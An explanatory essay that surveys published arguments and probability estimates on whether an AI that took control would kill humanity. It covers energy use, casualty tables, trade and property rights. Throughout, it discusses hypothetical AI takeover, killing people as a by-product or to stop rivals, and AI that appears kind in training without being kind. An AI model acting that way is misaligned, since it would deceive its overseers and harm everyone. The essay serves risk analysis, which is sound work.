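Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argued for the first view in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, they reply to people who hope that an AI would keep us around for something we do well, such as making art or discovering truths. They test the idea on a goal that nobody feels sentimental about, which is symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical and people make symmetrical things, such as car wheels, so an AI that loved symmetry might seem to have a reason to keep us. They think this hope fails at each step:

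1. The AI could turn the same atoms into something more symmetrical than a person, or into factories that make symmetrical objects faster than people do.
2. Even if its idea of symmetry somehow favoured humans, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible. It could clone the best ones or engineer better ones.
3. It would keep those humans in whatever way cost least, probably in something like a farm.

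Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with chickens, which farmers keep because nobody has a cheaper way to make eggs. Breeders have changed the birds so much that some grow breasts too heavy to walk with, and start-ups are now trying to make meat without animals. So usefulness hasn't given chickens good lives, and it may not preserve farm animals forever. The 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in pods as a source of power, is an example of the mistake Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. A human body gives off about 100 watts but needs at least that much energy from food, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

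They conclude that an AI would keep people alive, healthy and free only if it cared about them at least a little. That still doesn't explain why an AI with no feelings either way would go to the trouble of getting rid of them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives three reasons:

- **Energy.** Living things contain energy that an AI could use. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of the living world yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area.
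- **Sunlight.** An AI that surrounded the sun with solar collectors would freeze the Earth without ever touching it.
- **Rivals.** People who had just built one superintelligent AI might build another, which could threaten the first.

A common objection is that the solar system is so large that an AI could leave the Earth alone and use the rest. Soares answers that the AI wouldn't have to choose, because it could take everything that yields more energy than collecting it uses.

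In an essay called *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky works out what sparing us would cost. The Earth catches about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the sun's light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault doesn't hand $77 to strangers merely because he can afford to. (The price could be higher. The Earth moves, so collectors that couldn't steer would have to stay out of a thin band all the way round its orbit. That band is about one part in 23,000 of the sphere around the sun, or $7 million of Arnault's money. Collectors that stepped aside as the Earth's light passed would bring the price back down to about $77.)

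Yudkowsky argues only that being able to spare something easily is not a reason to give it up. He accepts that Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, and that an AI that wanted people to live could easily spare the resources they needed.

### By-products of industry and deliberate killing

An AI could kill people as a by-product of its industry, by taking their sunlight or burning their forests, or deliberately, to keep them from building a rival. Even a slight preference for human survival might prevent the by-product deaths, because the AI would only have to work around people. The same preference would be much less likely to stop an AI that saw people as a threat.

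Readers of Soares's essay doubted that people would be much of a threat by then. One pointed out that an AI civilisation could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, and that this wouldn't take a large amount of resources compared with keeping the person fed. Another thought the AI could destroy human technology, since eight billion people without it wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. As that reader admitted, most people rely on global supply chains to stay alive. Destroying technology would therefore cause mass death, though some people who grow their own food might survive.

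### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt, in his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, agrees with Soares that AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill everyone, but he doesn't think a complete lack of motive is very likely. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction, and that on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. He counts extinction as literal only if it happens within 300 years.

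The estimate depends heavily on how little an AI would lose by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. During any delay, some distant galaxies would move out of reach because the universe is expanding. If the galaxies an AI could reach disappeared at a steady rate over 10 billion years (a round number for illustration), a one-year delay would lose it one ten-billionth of them. Greenblatt puts the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use.

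Greenblatt thinks a very small motive would therefore often be enough for an AI to spare people. The AI might care slightly about people because of its training, or it might expect others, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for sparing them. He also counts "acausal trade" as a possible motive, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other wants and act as if they had made a deal.

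He gives an 85% chance that at least a small motive exists, and a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or roughly 70%. He also allows for perhaps a 30% chance that the AI cares much more than that, and for the possibility that it doesn't want to expand quickly. He ends up with about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity, and a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He gives no calculation for the difference between the last two figures.

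Industry is the largest of his three causes of extinction:

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A 25% chance that a large share of people die, which includes the cases where everyone does |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average, provided industry doesn't kill everyone |
| AIs that actively want to kill people, or do something to them that amounts to killing | 4% | An 8% chance of many deaths |

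These add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. (If the causes were independent, some cases would overlap and the total would be about 22%, but the inputs are too imprecise for this to matter.) In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds another 26 percentage points to the average and brings it to roughly half of humanity, or more than four billion people.

On these numbers, everyone dies in one case out of four and the toll in the other three could be almost anything, so the average doesn't mean that a takeover would probably kill half of us. Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself might kill most people or hardly anyone. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill on a large scale, because it would have more trouble securing victory any other way, and failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many people too. But an AI might spare people because it needed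 human allies for a while.

His estimates have also changed. In a comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would kill the rest if it did, which makes a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later edited the comment, lowering the 50% to perhaps 20%.

### Christiano's version

Christiano made a similar argument in the same discussion. He thought a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, and criticised Soares for leaving out the quantities. He estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods they doubt exist, and other things that bring them no material benefit. Because the gain would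 be so small, he argued, even a slight preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources.

Christiano therefore ranked pure indifference below three other causes of death. He thought the most likely was a war between AIs, in which each had to grab resources quickly. Another was a weak AI that killed people to win, or carried out threats to make them back down. The third was an AI with an awkward preference, such as for turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

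This looks different from Greenblatt's table, where industry comes first, but much of the difference comes from how he and Christiano classify deaths. If competing AIs wreck the planet because none of them will risk slowing down, Greenblatt would count the deaths under industrial expansion and Christiano would count them under conflict.

### Whether a little kindness would be enough

In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, Yudkowsky agrees that an AI would need to care about us only a tiny bit to spare us. But he thinks building an AI that cares slightly would take as much work as building one that cares completely, just as someone has to write all of Windows 11 even for a computer that runs it only occasionally.

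The analogy seems right if someone has to build the caring on purpose, but Christiano argues that it could arise by accident. Nobody designed people to be kind to weaker creatures, yet he thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on them. AI systems learn from human writing, and developers train them to behave kindly, so he sees no good reason to be confident that their kindness would be a million times smaller than ours. But one species is a very small sample, and an AI system could behave kindly in training without being kind. When a reader asked Soares why today's language models, which seem to care about people, didn't count against his view, he replied that predicting what a caring person would say is little evidence of caring.

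Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a small preference for preserving humanity would lead to anything we'd like. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that an AI's preferences would interfere with one another. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change people.

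Caring about people could also mean different things. Suppose an AI set aside a billionth of its resources for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that nematode worms are people too, and build a paradise mainly for them because they are the most numerous animals. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Several of the futures they describe are horrible, but people survive in most of them, so they give more reason to doubt a good future than to expect literal extinction.

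The main factual disagreement is still whether AI would have any motive to keep people alive. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance at no more than 10–15%, and attributed most of that to possible dealings with aliens. In the table, only the chance of such a motive changes, while Greenblatt's 80% chance that a small motive would be enough stays the same.

| Chance of at least a small motive to spare people | Chance that it exists and is enough | Chance that it is missing or not enough |
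|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 68% | 32% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% |
| 15% (the top of the reader's range) | 12% | 88% |

Changing a single guess about the psychology of future AIs is enough to change the conclusion from most people probably surviving AI's industrial activity to almost everyone probably dying from it.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why an AI with only a small motive to spare people might not do so. The AI might be impatient and care far more about losing a month than about losing a billionth of its resources. It might never get round to sparing people, as large organisations rarely get round to tiny tasks that need few resources but fall outside their main work. Or it might be racing other AIs.

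Competition can make protecting people a serious disadvantage for one AI, even when it would barely slow AIs as a whole. Suppose one of two evenly matched AIs stops expanding its industry for a month to protect people. If industry doubles every year, that AI ends the month with about 49% of their combined industry. If it doubles every week, the AI ends with about 5%, and its rival can probably do as it likes. The two could avoid this by both agreeing to pause, so the danger comes from AIs that can't trust each other. Soares doubts that long fights over resources would happen at all, because he expects one AI to get far ahead quickly.

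An AI with enough motive to keep people alive might still not preserve the world we know. Greenblatt thinks keeping people on a healthy planet would take more resources than keeping them alive in a shelter while industry boiled the oceans. Keeping them only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, or less. An AI that cared very little about people might choose uploads, which many people would still consider death.

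### A higher estimate

John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone. He gives these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Everyone dies, or a tiny fraction live on in something like a zoo | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% | 63% |

He also says that, given a takeover, about 89% of people would die on average. That fits the table if takeovers account for the top two rows and about half of humanity dies in the middle row, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 89%.

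On the same reading, the top row makes up about 78% of takeovers. This is not directly comparable to Greenblatt's 25% for literal extinction, because Levin's row includes cases where people survive in zoos. If half of the cases in that row left some people alive in captivity, Levin's figure for literal extinction would be 39%. The estimates of average deaths are easier to compare, and Levin is more pessimistic, with 89% against Greenblatt's figure of about 50%.

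One of his reasons is that people would fight back as industry made the planet unliveable, which would give an AI that had been killing them by accident a motive to do it on purpose. He also thinks defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail, as when a pandemic overwhelms the hospitals and the death rate jumps.

Levin draws a comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill half the passengers and spare the rest. The comparison's weakness is that passengers all hit the ground together, while humanity is spread over every continent, with some people far more exposed than others. That is why RAND found it so hard to describe a catastrophe that reached everyone. Levin's account better fits an AI with more power than it needs to win than one that is only just strong enough.

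Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how many galaxies it would lose by sparing us. He thinks that when today's systems defy people, it is usually because they have become deluded or malicious. An AI like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests.

### Whether AI would keep people for trade

A more hopeful idea is that AI could always gain from trading with us, even if it was better than us at everything. This idea relies on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in the early nineteenth century. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

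| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at both jobs, but it is especially good at making buns. If it makes all 60 buns and half the hot dogs it needs, then trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same meal for less work.

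The principle is sound, but it doesn't guarantee that people can earn a living. According to an Econlib article on AI, it shows that both sides benefit from trade, but not how they divide the benefits. If a robot costs $1 an hour to run and works ten times as fast as a person, nobody would pay a person more than 10 cents an hour for the same job. Someone who worked 12 hours a day would earn $1.20. If food and shelter cost $5 a day, they would starve, even though the trade left them better off than earning nothing.

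People could ignore the robots and work for one another, as they do now, if they still had land, water and energy. But an AI might have a more profitable use for those resources. Horses were replaced, even though they kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, because engines did the job for less than the price of hay. Europe now has about 90% fewer horses than in 1890.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* identifies a deeper problem, which is that trade is only sure to benefit those who can refuse it. In Ricardo's example, England and Portugal trade wine and cloth, but either can stop and make its own, so each must do at least as well from trading as it would alone. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal and ordered everyone there to make wine, the dictator would still want an efficient division of labour, but the Portuguese could no longer refuse, and the dictator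 would decide how well they lived. Horses were always in the same position as the conquered Portuguese.

An AI that had seized effectively all power would be in the dictator's position. It could force people to work if their work was worth having, and take their land if the land was worth more. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people who already have some guarantee of protection, but that trade adds no security for people without one.

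### Whether property rights could protect people

Some people hope the law could provide the guarantee. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AIs are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best move is to disempower or destroy the other, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer peace. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and go to court, as companies can, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more than fighting. Their proposal relies on AIs wanting to buy human labour, so it offers the most protection before AI can manage without us.

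In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi, who works at the AI company Mechanize, imagines people living on rents and dividends while AIs do all the work. The other 49 American states could easily seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth. Assadi thinks the biggest reason they don't is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. Many different AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave people's property alone.

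The interviewer Daniel Filan tests this in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) by asking why the AIs wouldn't deny property rights only to owners who produce nothing, since that would exclude people without threatening any working AI. Assadi replies that today's AIs will become obsolete too, and an AI that expects better models to replace it won't want a rule that takes everything from those who are no longer useful. Filan points out that this argument depends on AI progress continuing. Assadi answers that if upgrades could stop AIs from falling behind, perhaps people could upgrade as well, but Filan thinks upgrading software would be much easier than upgrading brains.

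Assadi says the argument fails if one AI can defeat everybody by itself, because it then has no other AIs to frighten and no practical reason not to steal everything. He thinks a gradual arrival of many kinds of AI is more likely, and gives rapid self-improvement of AI software only a 5–10% chance. He also accepts that British settlers in nineteenth-century Tasmania may have gained by taking everything from the island's people, with whom they shared no legal system.

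Trade and property give AIs reasons not to attempt a takeover. After a takeover, nothing would force a single victor to keep its promises, so trade and property would help people only if the victors were numerous, wary of each other and already used to human law.

### What the disagreement changes

Several of these disputes are over facts we might learn more about. We don't know whether AIs would care about people at all, whether one AI or many would end up in charge, or how much it would slow them down to spare us. Evidence about how AI systems form their preferences would help most, because Greenblatt's estimate depends most on those preferences.

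Other disputes are about what counts as extinction. Soares and Greenblatt could expect the same events and still give different odds of it. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but if it replaced us with an improved copy of humanity, he would still say it had killed us. He also finds it plausible that an AI would save scans of our brains and sell them to aliens. Greenblatt might call that survival if the scanned people later woke up and were glad of it.

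Greenblatt doesn't think the answer should change many decisions. A policy that cuts the chance of a takeover by one percentage point would save about 21 million lives in expectation if a takeover would kill 25% of people on average, and about 75 million if it would kill 90%. Either figure would justify an enormous effort, and the policy would also make it less likely that the survivors lose control of their future for good. Christiano similarly says that his overall concern about AI would be much the same whether the chance of billions of deaths was 10%, 50% or 90%.

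One commenter on Soares's essay disagreed about what to tell the public, arguing that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them they will almost certainly die could therefore win their support under false pretences if their real chance of dying after a takeover is closer to even. The commenter compared this to a climate activist claiming that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

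At least one practical choice does depend on how people would die. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives in failed or partial takeovers even if they did nothing to stop AI from taking control in the end. Better defences against pandemics, for example, would help a lot if most of the deaths came from the struggle for power, but very little if they came decades later from industry that had made the planet unliveable.
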